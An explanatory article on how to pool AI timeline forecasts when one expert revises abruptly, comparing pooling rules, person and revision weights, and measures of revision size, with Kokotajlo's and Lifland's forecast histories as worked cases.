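# How to weight abrupt expert revisions when pooling AI timeline forecasts

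## AI timeline forecasts and how they are pooled

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone, such as doing any desk job as well as a skilled person. Informed people disagree about such dates by decades, so anyone who has to plan around them tends to combine several people's forecasts into one, called the pool. The person or body that combines them is the aggregator, which can be a survey team, a forecasting website or a lone analyst.

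Suppose five people have each named the year by which they think a milestone is as likely as not to have arrived: 2034, 2036, 2038, 2040 and 2045. The forecaster who said 2040, a prominent expert, then changes the date to 2029, while the other four say nothing new. The aggregator has to recompute the pool and decide whether to give the expert more weight than before, less, or the same. An abrupt revision is a change like this one, in one person's forecast of one milestone, that is large compared with that person's usual changes. For example, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, brought forward their dates for AI that could replace a company's human researchers less than three months after their previous forecasts, and named one report on the pace of progress at Anthropic as the biggest reason.

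### What a forecast contains

The year 2040 in the example is shorthand for a complete timeline forecast, which is a probability distribution that gives the chance that the milestone will have arrived by each future date. The expert might at first have put 20% on arrival by the end of 2030, 50% by 2040 and 80% by 2070. The median year is the year when this probability reaches 50%, which here is 2040.

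A median does not show how widely a forecast is spread. The philosopher Toby Ord illustrates this in *Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026) with a forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo, a well-known proponent of early dates, held in early 2026 and has since revised. Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of its arriving by then. His median was 2030, and his 10th to 90th percentile range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord argues that most people would take a median of "four years" to mean roughly three to five, whereas Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance to less than a year and another 10% to more than 25 years.

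An aggregator can mistake a switch between summary statistics, such as from the most likely year to the median, for a revised forecast. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that several newspapers had compared its old most likely year with a new median and reported the difference as a delay.

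The format of the question also affects the forecast. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, half the respondents were asked for the year by which a milestone would be 50% likely, and their median answer was 20 years away. The other half were asked for the probability of the same milestone within 20 years, and their median answer was 30%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, describes this as a systematic effect in which people give later forecasts when the question fixes the year. An expert's forecast may therefore change when the question format changes, even if their opinion has not.

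### Why the milestone's definition matters

The same survey included forecasts of when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and of when machines will be able to do the same for every occupation. The pooled medians were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, although the dates should be close because occupations are made up of tasks. The 69-year gap is far wider than most disagreements between named experts.

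More precise question wording helps, but it can add conditions that change what a forecast means. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when most of its members would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. To qualify, a commercially available system has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert forecast was 2050, conditional on the event happening before 2100, and the median probability given to that condition was 80%. Together, these figures imply a chance of about 40% by 2050 and an unconditional median between 2050 and 2065. An aggregator who drops the condition would therefore report the panel's median as several years too early.

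One person can also consistently hold different dates for different milestones. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses a milestone called the Automated Coder, which is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. That should happen well before AI beats top experts at nearly everything, so a forecaster who gives the earlier date in one interview and the later date in the next has not changed their forecast. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charted prominent researchers' changing medians under a single definition of AGI and conceded that the definition was a bit of a stretch for some of them.

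Ord, however, defends a loose milestone, roughly the point at which AI could take over the world if it were misaligned and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress, because safety work has to be finished by then. When a checkable substitute such as "99% of current fully remote jobs" is met can depend on how hard the last 1% of those jobs happen to be. One of Ord's readers objects that people may argue for years over whether the loose threshold has been crossed. For pooling, this objection seems stronger than Ord's argument, because without a shared threshold we can't tell whether an expert has revised the forecast or only the definition.

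### Forming the pool

The simplest way to pool forecasts is to take a weighted average of probabilities. The aggregator fixes a date, multiplies each person's probability of arrival by that date by that person's weight, and adds up the results. Repeating this for every date produces a pooled curve. McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregating predictions from experts*, trace the method to work by Stone in 1961 and note that with equal weights it reduces to the plain average that Francis Galton took of a crowd's guesses in 1907. They found no consensus on the best method and no accepted theory for choosing one. Rules based on medians or odds can give different answers from the same forecasts.

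Suppose the five forecasters give probabilities of 30%, 20%, 20%, 20% and 10% that AI will arrive by the end of 2030. With equal weights, the pooled forecast is 20%. If the expert then moves from 20% to 70%, the pooled forecast rises to 30%.

Odds show how strong the evidence behind an expert's revision would have to be. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 20% is odds of 1 to 4 and 70% is odds of 7 to 3, which is about nine times as high. Evidence multiplies odds by the Bayes factor, which is how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. An expert who moves from 20% to 70% on the milestone arriving by 2030 is therefore acting as though they have seen evidence about nine times likelier if it arrives by then than if it does not.

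Forecasts in a pool need not have equal weights. The research group Epoch AI reviewed a set of forecasts, most of them from 2022, and asked its staff how likely each forecaster was to be well calibrated on the problem. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the things they call 70% likely come true, and likewise for other probabilities. Samotsvety, a team with a strong record in forecasting contests, received a weight of 0.40, the forecasting site Metaculus 0.23, the researcher Ajeya Cotra 0.17, the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky 0.12 and a survey of AI researchers 0.08. The five probabilities of arrival by 2050 average 57% with those weights and 53% with equal weights. Samotsvety then published significantly shorter timelines, and Epoch AI replaced the old figures with the new ones.

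### Person weight and revision weight

That replacement involved a second decision, separate from the 0.40. The share of the pool that goes to one forecaster is the person weight. The share that goes to a forecaster's new forecast, as against the same forecaster's earlier one, is the revision weight. Overwriting the old figure, as Epoch AI did, means a revision weight of 1. Ignoring the announcement means a revision weight of 0. Writing *w* for the person weight and *r* for the revision weight, and averaging the other forecasters equally:

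pool = *w* × [*r* × new + (1 − *r*) × old] + (1 − *w*) × average of the others

An aggregator who is uneasy about the expert's announcement could trust the expert less, which lowers *w* and pulls the pool towards the other four people, or discount the expert's new view, which lowers *r* and pulls the pool towards the expert's old view. How far the results differ depends on what that old view was. In each row below, the other four average 20%, and the expert starts with a person weight of one fifth.

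| Expert's move | Pool before | New view at full weight | Person weight halved | Revision weight halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 70% | 20% | 30% | 25% | 25% |
| 50% to 90% | 26% | 34% | 27% | 30% |
| 70% to 20% | 30% | 20% | 20% | 25% |

The two instructions give the same answer when the expert used to agree with the group, which may be why people confuse them. When the expert was already an outlier and moves further out, halving the person weight almost cancels the revision. Dropping the expert altogether would lower the pool to 20%, six points below where it stood before, even though the expert raised their estimate. When the expert moves into agreement with everyone else, the person weight no longer affects the pool, but a low revision weight keeps the pool higher by still counting the expert's old estimate, which nobody holds any longer.

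A poor record on past questions is a reason to lower the person weight, while a habit of revising sharply at each piece of news and drifting back afterwards is a reason to lower the revision weight. An expert's admission of having been wrong cannot justify a low revision weight, because that would give some weight back to the forecast the expert has just rejected.

Working systems tend to blend the two. Metaculus publishes a recency-weighted median of its users' standing forecasts, and aims to respond to big changes of opinion while staying fairly insensitive to outliers. When a user revises a forecast, the new one replaces the old and gets more weight because it is more recent. A user who reaffirms an unchanged forecast also gains weight. Metaculus promoted this option in *Now you can reaffirm your predictions*, partly because it should improve the pooled forecast.

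*Kairosis* (Hassoun, Powell and MacKay, 2024) presents a method that discounts each old forecast according to the estimated probability that the crowd's opinion has shifted since it was made. Earlier methods reduce weights exponentially with age or keep only the newest 20% of forecasts. On a Metaculus question about whether Donald Trump would be president in 2019, the new method gave forecasts made before an apparent shift in August 2017 weights under 0.25, and later ones weights between 0.8 and 1. But the data do not identify individual forecasters, so an old forecast loses weight whether its author has changed their mind or just not returned to the site.

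### More, less or the same

The argument for giving an abrupt revision more weight is that large changes usually have a cause, so the expert has probably learned something the other four have not yet considered. An expert willing to abandon a public position may also be paying closer attention than experts who never change theirs.

The argument for giving the expert less weight is that, by their own account, their forecast was badly wrong until they revised it. Someone who changes a forecast by eleven years in one revision may do so again, in either direction.

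The argument for leaving the expert's weight unchanged is that a single revision is consistent with both explanations, and the aggregator cannot tell which is true. Credentials do not settle the question. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by 80,000 Hours, reviews five groups of forecasters and gives a reason to doubt each: company leaders see the next systems first but have an incentive to hype them, published researchers know the technology but have no particular skill at forecasting, and skilled forecasters either know less about AI or were selected for their interest in it. On this view, the expert keeps a one-fifth weight in the pool, and the new forecast replaces the old one.

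### Why scores come too late

Performance weighting, the usual way to decide how much to trust each forecaster, scores their forecasts and sets person weights by those scores. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. If the milestone arrives by the end of 2030, the expert's old forecast of 20% scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 and the new one of 70% scores 0.09. If it does not arrive by then, the old forecast scores 0.04 and the new one 0.49.

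The outcome would strongly favor one of the two forecasts over the other, but perhaps not until January 2031, after the plans that depended on the pool have been made. Even then, it would be only one result. Events with a 20% probability do happen, and calibration can only be measured over many questions.

Older forecasts offer little evidence of how well people predict events ten or more years ahead. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for a track record of such predictions and found hardly anything usable. Some could be checked, such as a 1980 forecast that the world would hold 6.35 billion people in 2000, but many were too vague, such as a 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Forecasters rarely stated how confident they were, and there was seldom a naive baseline to show whether the question had been hard. Present-day AI forecasters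 have partly fixed these problems by giving probabilities and writing definitions, but their long-range forecasts will still take years to check.

Aggregators can score forecasters sooner by using seed questions, whose answers are already known or soon will be, but skill on those questions may not carry over to AI timelines. Epoch AI points out in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* that two people can expect the same results on AI benchmarks and still disagree about AGI by decades, because one of them thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to it. Scoring both on benchmarks would not settle that disagreement. Skill in other subjects is an even less certain guide. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of AI forecasts and found that superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, had underestimated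 progress the most, while company leaders had been only a little too optimistic.

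## Large revisions on record and how to measure them

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who forecast together at the AI Futures Project, have moved their forecast dates for advanced AI both earlier and later, sometimes by months and sometimes by decades. They have kept a dated list of these changes and usually explained them, so their record is a good one for working out what counts as a large revision.

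### Kokotajlo and Lifland up to January 2026

Lifland compiled the list for the AI Futures Project. It tracks each man's median date for AGI, which the group now defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo did not always use that definition, so the table lists the milestone used for each forecast.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Milestone |
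|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 (inferred) | Machines match human intelligence |
| Early 2020 | 2050 (inferred) | Human-level machine intelligence |
| November 2020 | 2030 | "Point of no return" |
| August 2021 | 2029 | Unspecified ("AI timelines") |
| December 2022 | 2027 | AGI |
| November 2023 | 2027 | AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs |
| February 2025 | 2028 | AGI |
| April 2025 | 2028 | Intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement |
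| August 2025 | End of 2029 | AGI |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The biggest drop, 20 years, is the least certain. In early 2020 Kokotajlo put 40% on human-level machine intelligence by 2040, and Lifland later guessed that this meant a median of about 2050. In November Kokotajlo put 50% on reaching the "point of no return", after which people can no longer change how things turn out, by 2030. The 20-year drop therefore compares a guessed median for one milestone with a forecast for another. Kokotajlo's own numbers still changed a lot in less than a year, from 40% by 2040 to about 50% by 2030.

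Kokotajlo's median stayed at 2027 for two years after December 2022. He then moved it to 2028, mainly because of an argument that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were developing about the gaps between benchmark scores and real work. He said an apparent slowdown in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, had probably made him more open to the argument.

The next revision to a later date, in August 2025, followed a conversation with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt wrote that the length of programming task AI models could complete, measured by the time a human would need, was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024. But Greenblatt had seen fairly good arguments for much faster progress, and the large jumps they implied had not happened. Forecasters can reasonably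 move a date later when progress speeds up, if they had expected it to speed up more.

Lifland started from a later date. In 2021 his median for transformative AI was about 2060, partly because he thought that people who go into AI tend to already expect it soon. He moved to 2050 in July 2022, after badly underestimating progress on two benchmarks. His later medians were for AGI, and they fell from 2038 in January 2024 to 2035 in mid-2024, 2032 in December 2024 and 2031 in April 2025. He then moved his median later again, to 2033 in July 2025 and 2035 in November, as the group corrected its forecasting model and then built a new one.

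Lifland's largest revision moved his forecast 12 years earlier, from 2050 to 2038, during an 18-month gap in the record. He no longer remembers exactly why he made it. He may have changed his mind in a week or gradually over the year and a half, and a chart would look the same either way.

### Earlier dates in 2026

Both men moved earlier in April 2026. The group was by then reporting mainly on the Automated Coder, its milestone for automated software engineering.

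| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder, at the fastest feasible pace | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher, without a deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo and Lifland also moved their AGI medians about a year and a half earlier in their April update, to roughly mid-2029 for Kokotajlo and mid-2033 for Lifland. New models had continued the fast trend in task length, and both men shortened their estimates of its doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland.

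Kokotajlo also changed his mind about what the milestone requires. He had thought that an Automated Coder would need to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a human three years, but he cut this to one year because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This change removes about 1.6 doublings. At a steady four months per doubling, it brings his forecast forward by a little over six months, which is more than a third of his revision.

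The August change was smaller. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes its dates as slightly earlier and its evidence as noticeably better. The update added two methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates.

The AI Futures Project also changed the question its forecasters were answering. It had never settled whether the forecasts allowed for governments slowing AI down. Its supplementary materials implied that they did, but some forecasters assumed that they did not. From August on, every forecast is conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. A forecaster who had been allowing for a slowdown would now give an earlier date without having learned anything about the technology.

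### The November 2026 forecast

The next revision was a response to a report on Anthropic by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR's team spent 11 weeks examining internal performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. As Lorica (2026) recounts in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration.

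Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was progressing at about 1.7 times its historical rate. Their own model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November 2026 below 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive they had.

They now forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

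In one method, they ran the old model many times and kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median date of February 2027. Simpler methods gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, and the simplest projected the recent pace forward without assuming further acceleration. So the new forecast did not depend entirely on a model that had just failed, although nearly all the methods relied on recent data from Anthropic.

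METR's estimate is uncertain. The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and Lorica notes that it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. A figure of 1.4 would have been closer to the AI Futures model's forecast than 1.7 was. Outsiders cannot easily check which figure is more accurate, because Anthropic's redactions to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

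Not everyone who took the report seriously revised their forecasts as much. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also complained that many people revising their dates should have done so months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their own pace. If he is right, some of these revisions were abrupt only in that people announced them all at once.

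### Other forecasters

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural network research, made one of the best-known revisions. In interviews in spring 2023 he said he had until recently expected general-purpose AI to be 20 to 50 years away, and by May he was predicting 5 to 20 years, without much confidence. The midpoints of those ranges are 35 and 12.5 years, so his estimate of the time remaining fell by nearly two thirds. But he attached no probabilities to either range, and he gave the earlier one from memory, which is weaker evidence than a forecast written down at the time.

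The roboticist Hans Moravec instead moved his forecast later, from 2010 to 2040. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he predicted that a supercomputer would match the human brain's computing power before 2010. In *Robot*, published in 1999, he predicted machines with human-level intelligence around 2040. Such machines need more than computing power, so at least part of the 30-year shift comes from the difference between the two milestones.

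FutureSearch's chart of individual forecasters gives some idea of how common revisions are. It includes people who had made at least two dated forecasts and indicated their uncertainty. In 2023 and 2024, most of them moved their forecasts earlier. In 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford moved theirs later, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Everyone on the chart who revised between January and April 2026 moved their forecast earlier.

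The chart is better evidence of which way experts revised their forecasts than of how much. Its author rounded the forecasts to four dates, so an August forecast could appear as "late 2025", and had to guess at some of the ranges to make them comparable. Some people also changed their definition of AGI between forecasts. The chart leaves out anyone who gave a date once and never returned to it, which probably makes experts seem to change their minds more than they do.

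A fixed panel avoids that last problem. In summer 2025, and again in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts and superforecasters how large AI's impact would be by 2040. They answered on a ten-level scale, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Of the 264 people who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their first forecast, 15% raised it by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one level.

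This group looks much steadier than the forecasters on the chart, but one level is a large change on this scale. An expert could go from expecting AI to matter as much as the credit card to expecting it to matter as much as electricity and still count among the 74%. Another summary of the same answers shows more movement, with the share of experts who thought level 8 the most likely outcome rising from 38% to 53%.

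Two surveys nine months apart also miss any change that reverses in between. Lifland's AGI median was 2033 in July 2025, 2035 in November and about mid-2033 in April 2026. Kokotajlo's was the end of 2029 in August 2025, the end of 2030 in January 2026 and about mid-2029 in April. If the panel had surveyed them only on the first and last of these dates, their forecasts would have seemed to barely change.

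### Years, proportions and probabilities

The obvious measure of a revision, the number of years between the old and new medians, makes changes to near dates look small compared with changes to distant ones. In 2026, moving a median from 2050 to 2030 is a change of 20 years and cuts the time remaining from 24 years to 4, a factor of six. Moving it from 2030 to 2028 is a change of only two years, but it halves the time remaining.

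An aggregator can also ask how far the revision changes the probability of arrival by a fixed date. This depends on the whole distribution. The simplest assumption is that the milestone has the same chance of arriving in every year that it has not yet arrived, in which case a median *m* years away gives

probability of arrival within *t* years = 1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*)

and the two moves compare as follows.

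| | Median moves from 2050 to 2030 | Median moves from 2030 to 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in years | 20 | 2 |
| Time remaining | 24 years to 4 | 4 years to 2 |
| Chance of arrival by 2028 | 6% to 29% | 29% to 50% |
| Chance of arrival by 2030 | 11% to 50% | 50% to 75% |
| Chance of arrival by 2050 | 50% to 98% | 98% to over 99.9% |

The two-year revision changes the 2028 probability by 21 percentage points and the 20-year revision changes it by 24, so the two matter almost equally to someone whose plans depend on 2028. The two-year revision hardly matters to someone planning for 2050. If the pool will inform a decision with a deadline, the best measure of a revision is how much it changes the probability by that deadline.

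The proportional change in time remaining works better for comparing one person's revisions over many years, because it doesn't depend on choosing a date. Here are some of Kokotajlo's revisions, with the old and new times remaining both counted from the month of the revision. A year without a month means the middle of that year, the convention Lifland used for his list.

| Revision | Milestone | Change in median | Years remaining | Factor |
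|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | Human-level AI, then point of no return | 20 years earlier | 29.6 to 9.6 | 3.1 |
| December 2022 | AGI | 2 years earlier | 6.5 to 4.5 | 1.4 |
| August 2025 | AGI | 1.5 years later | 2.9 to 4.4 | 1.5 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | About 1.3 years earlier | 3.6 to 2.3 | 1.6 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | About 0.6 years earlier | 1.9 to 1.3 | 1.5 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | At least 1 year earlier | 2.1 to 1.1 or less | 1.9 or more |

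The November 2026 revision could be smaller in years than the August 2025 one, which attracted far less attention. But it is the largest since 2020 as a proportion of the time remaining, though perhaps not by much, since Kokotajlo's usual revision already changes that time by a factor of about 1.5. The "slightly" earlier dates of August 2026 were a revision of the usual size by this measure.

Lifland's November revision was probably larger than Kokotajlo's, although both arrived at the same forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Lifland's August median for the Automated Coder was January 2030, and an AI that can replace researchers should come no sooner than one that can replace programmers. If so, he cut his estimate of the time remaining from at least 3.1 years to at most 1.1, a factor of more than 2.5. An aggregator who recorded only the group's new forecast would miss this difference.

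Proportions can also mislead, because they become very large when little time is left. Moving a median from four months away to two halves the remaining time, but it might reflect only a delayed product launch. When the median is less than about a year away, the change in probability by a fixed date is a safer measure.

The passage of time complicates all three measures. Suppose a forecaster thinks in January 2026 that a milestone has an even chance of arriving within two years, and that the chance is the same in every year. If it has not arrived by January 2027, the same opinion gives a median of January 2029. The date has moved back by a year although the forecaster has learned only that the milestone didn't arrive in 2026. The time remaining can also shrink while the date stays the same. Kokotajlo kept his median at 2027 from December 2022 to January 2025, while the time remaining fell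 from about four and a half years to two and a half. Counting both the old and the new date from the day of the revision, as in the table above, stops an unchanged date from looking like a revision, but a date that moves back only because time has passed still looks like one.

Forecasters who publish rarely also appear to make bigger changes than those who publish often. The AI Futures Project planned to update every quarter. A forecaster whose views shifted in the same way but who published every two years would show fewer and perhaps larger revisions, so it makes sense to compare a revision with the same forecaster's earlier ones over similar intervals.

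### Checks before calling a revision abrupt

These measures help only if the two dates are comparable. Before calling a revision abrupt, an aggregator should check that both dates refer to the same milestone, are the same statistic, come from the same person, and appear in that person's own published forecasts. The reports that Kokotajlo had moved from 2027 to 2034 fail all four checks.

In October 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) gave 2034 as Kokotajlo's new median for AGI. A few paragraphs later, it gave the same year as the date for superintelligence, which would come after AGI.

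The 2027 figure came from *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025, and was close to the year they thought most likely. It was not a median either; Kokotajlo's median at the time was 2028. For the other figure in the comparison, several newspapers used the output of the group's new model with every input set to its median. The AI Futures Project warns that this output can differ significantly from the model's median forecast.

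For example, suppose a milestone requires two steps, and each is equally likely to take one, two or nine years. The median for each step is two years, so a model run on the medians gives a total of four years. But there are nine equally likely combinations, and their median total is ten years.

When the newspapers wrote about the model, its website displayed results based on Lifland's estimates by default, and Lifland expected AGI about four years later than Kokotajlo did. The site labeled the estimates as Lifland's, but reporters attributed them to Kokotajlo. The group has since changed the default to Kokotajlo's estimates.

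The AI Futures Project corrected the reported figures on its blog on 27 January 2026. Kokotajlo's median had moved about two and a half years later, from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030, and most of that move had happened by August 2025. Counted from January 2026, the actual revision doubled the time remaining, over nine months and in several steps, whereas the reported one would have made it nearly six times as long.

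By the time Voss's article appeared, Kokotajlo had also moved his forecast earlier twice. An aggregator who relied on the article would have recorded his forecast as 2034, when he was giving a Superhuman AI Researcher an even chance of arriving before 2029.

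## How a revised forecast enters the pool

Suppose five experts estimate the chance that AI will reach some milestone by the end of 2030. Four of them say 10%, 15%, 20% and 30%. The fifth says 20%, then revises this to 70% a year later. How far the pooled forecast moves depends on the fifth expert's weight, the rule for combining the forecasts, how the aggregator treats year-old forecasts, and whether the earlier 20% still counts.

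### Three pooling rules

With equal weights, three simple rules give the results below. Here *p* is an expert's probability, *o* = *p*/(1 − *p*) is the same forecast as odds, and *n* is the number of experts.

| Rule | Formula | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | (*p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ)/*n* | 19% | 29% |
| Median | Middle value of the sorted forecasts | 20% | 20% |
| Geometric mean of odds | *O* = (*o*₁ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*), then *O*/(1 + *O*) | 18% | 26% |

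The mean rises by 10 points, a fifth of the expert's 50-point change. The geometric mean of the odds rises by a factor of about 1.6, the fifth root of the 9.3-fold increase in the expert's odds.

The median doesn't change because the fifth expert started at the middle value, which another expert also holds. As long as the other four keep their forecasts, the fifth can only move the median between 15% and 20%, so forecasts of 20%, 70% and 99% from that expert all produce the same pooled forecast. The median does change when a revision crosses it. If five experts name 2034, 2036, 2038, 2040 and 2045, and the one who said 2040 switches to 2029, the median year falls from 2038 to 2036. It would fall by the same amount if that expert had switched to 2035 or any earlier year.

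The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the mean for an aggregator who believes that one expert is well calibrated and has all the relevant information, but who can't tell which one. The right probability is then the average of the experts' forecasts. The mean also limits how far an unreliable expert can move the pool. In our example, the pool stays between 15% and 35% whatever the fifth expert forecasts.

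The post's main argument is that the mean keeps probabilities consistent. For example, three experts might forecast whether the milestone arrives by 2030, between 2031 and 2050, or later, with each putting 50% on a different outcome and 25% on each of the other two. The mean gives every outcome one third. The geometric mean of odds gives every outcome 32.5%, which adds up to only 97.5%. It also gives 67.5% for arrival by 2050. Subtracting the 32.5% for arrival by 2030 leaves 35% for the middle period, but pooling that period directly gives 32.5%.

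One reader suggested rescaling the results to add up to 100%. The post's author replied that the probability of arrival by 2030 would then depend on which other questions the aggregator happened to ask. For timelines, a workable compromise is to pool only the probabilities of arrival *by* each date and get the rest by subtraction.

One weakness of the mean is that it is insensitive to differences between small probabilities. Adamczewski compares two experts who say 1% and 10% with two who say 0.1% and 10%. The mean falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. A skeptic who cuts an already small probability tenfold therefore barely changes the mean, while an expert who moves from 20% to 70% changes it a lot.

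The mean also tends to be too spread out. McAndrew and colleagues describe Ranjan and Gneiting's result that a weighted average of well-calibrated distributions is too wide to be well calibrated. Some aggregators correct for this by pushing the pool away from the prior, which is safe only if the experts have different evidence.

The geometric mean of odds suits experts who agree about the strength of new evidence but started from different forecasts. Suppose that before the revision, all five experts read a report that they consider three times likelier if the milestone will arrive by 2030 than if it won't. Each expert triples their odds, and the pool rises from 18% to 40%. Tripling the odds of the old pool also gives 40%, so it doesn't matter whether the aggregator updates before or after pooling. This property is called external Bayesianity. The arithmetic mean of the probabilities lacks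 it, but the difference here is small. Pooling the five new forecasts gives 40.3%, and tripling the odds of the old mean gives 41.3%.

The drawback is that one very confident expert can dominate the pool. If the fifth expert said 99% instead of 70%, the geometric mean of odds would be 42%, and at 99.9% it would be 54%. The arithmetic mean would be 35% in both cases. A single forecast of exactly 0% or 100% sets the pooled forecast to that same value, so this rule only makes sense if the aggregator is willing to accept extreme forecasts as stated.

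*When to use the median.* The median is a good choice when some forecasts are probably careless and the aggregator can't identify them. It doesn't reflect how extreme those forecasts are or, for the same reason, how far an expert's forecast has moved.

A reply to the same post describes a simulation that is closer to the problem of revisions. The probability of an event starts at 50% and drifts as news comes in. Each expert looks once, at a random moment, and reports the current probability. Experts who looked later know more, and their forecasts tend to be further from 50%, so a rule that gives extreme forecasts more influence should do better. The geometric mean of odds is such a rule, and it beat the mean, by more when the news was more volatile.

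But in that model, an aggregator who knows which expert looked at the news last should copy that expert and ignore the rest, which would make the pool 70% in our example. This is probably the strongest case for adopting a revision in full, but it depends on all the experts reading the same news and interpreting it correctly. People who forecast AI timelines often read the same report and predict different dates, so the latest forecaster may have interpreted the evidence differently as well as seen more of it.

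### The rule can matter as much as the weight

Person weights work in all three rules. In the mean, each weight multiplies that person's probability, and in the geometric mean, it becomes an exponent on that person's odds. For the median, the aggregator sorts the forecasts and takes the one where the running total of weights passes half of the full total. The table shows the pool after the revision, with the other four experts each weighted at one.

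| Weight of the fifth expert | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 19% | 17.5% | 18% |
| Half | 24% | 20% | 22% |
| One | 29% | 20% | 26% |
| Two | 36% | 25% | 32% |

Switching from the equal-weight mean of all five forecasts to their median lowers the pooled forecast by nine points, to 20%. Halving the expert's weight in the mean lowers it by about five points. Excluding the expert and taking the mean of the other four forecasts gives 19%. Taking the median therefore has almost the same effect as excluding the expert, though it looks neutral rather than harsh.

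The median also moves in jumps. It reaches 30% when the expert's weight is just above two, and 70% when it is just above four. A small disagreement about the weight can therefore change the median greatly or not at all.

An aggregator who can choose both the rule and the weight can get any answer from 19% to 36%, so it's better to fix the rule before the revision arrives. Otherwise, an aggregator who finds the new forecast implausible can switch to the median and still sound principled.

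### What the rule did to a survey of AI researchers

Adamczewski's analysis shows how much these choices matter with real forecasts. It uses the 2023 survey of AI researchers mentioned earlier, one of several by the research group AI Impacts. Each respondent gave three points on a curve, such as the years by which a milestone would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each person's points, then averaged the probabilities for each year. Adamczewski used the median instead, and combined the question about automating all tasks with the one about automating all occupations.

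| Milestone and rule | 20% likely by | 50% likely by | 80% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The 50% date for occupations is slightly earlier here than the 2116 that the survey's authors published.)

The most striking change is at the late end of the forecast, where the date moves from 2843 for occupations to 2103 for the two questions combined. But the last row changes the milestone as well as the rule, so it doesn't isolate the effect of using the median. Adamczewski also compared the mean and the median on each of six milestones, including the automation of truck drivers, surgeons and AI researchers. Each time, the median started below the mean and later rose above it, which made the forecast narrower.

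This is because the answers are lopsided. For 2040 and 2060, most respondents gave the automation of all occupations a very low probability, and a minority with high probabilities pulled the mean up. For 2500, most were nearly certain it would have happened, and a minority of doubters pulled the mean down. An expert who suddenly adopts an early date joins the minority raising the mean for the near years, but the median for those years won't reflect the change until many others have made the same revision.

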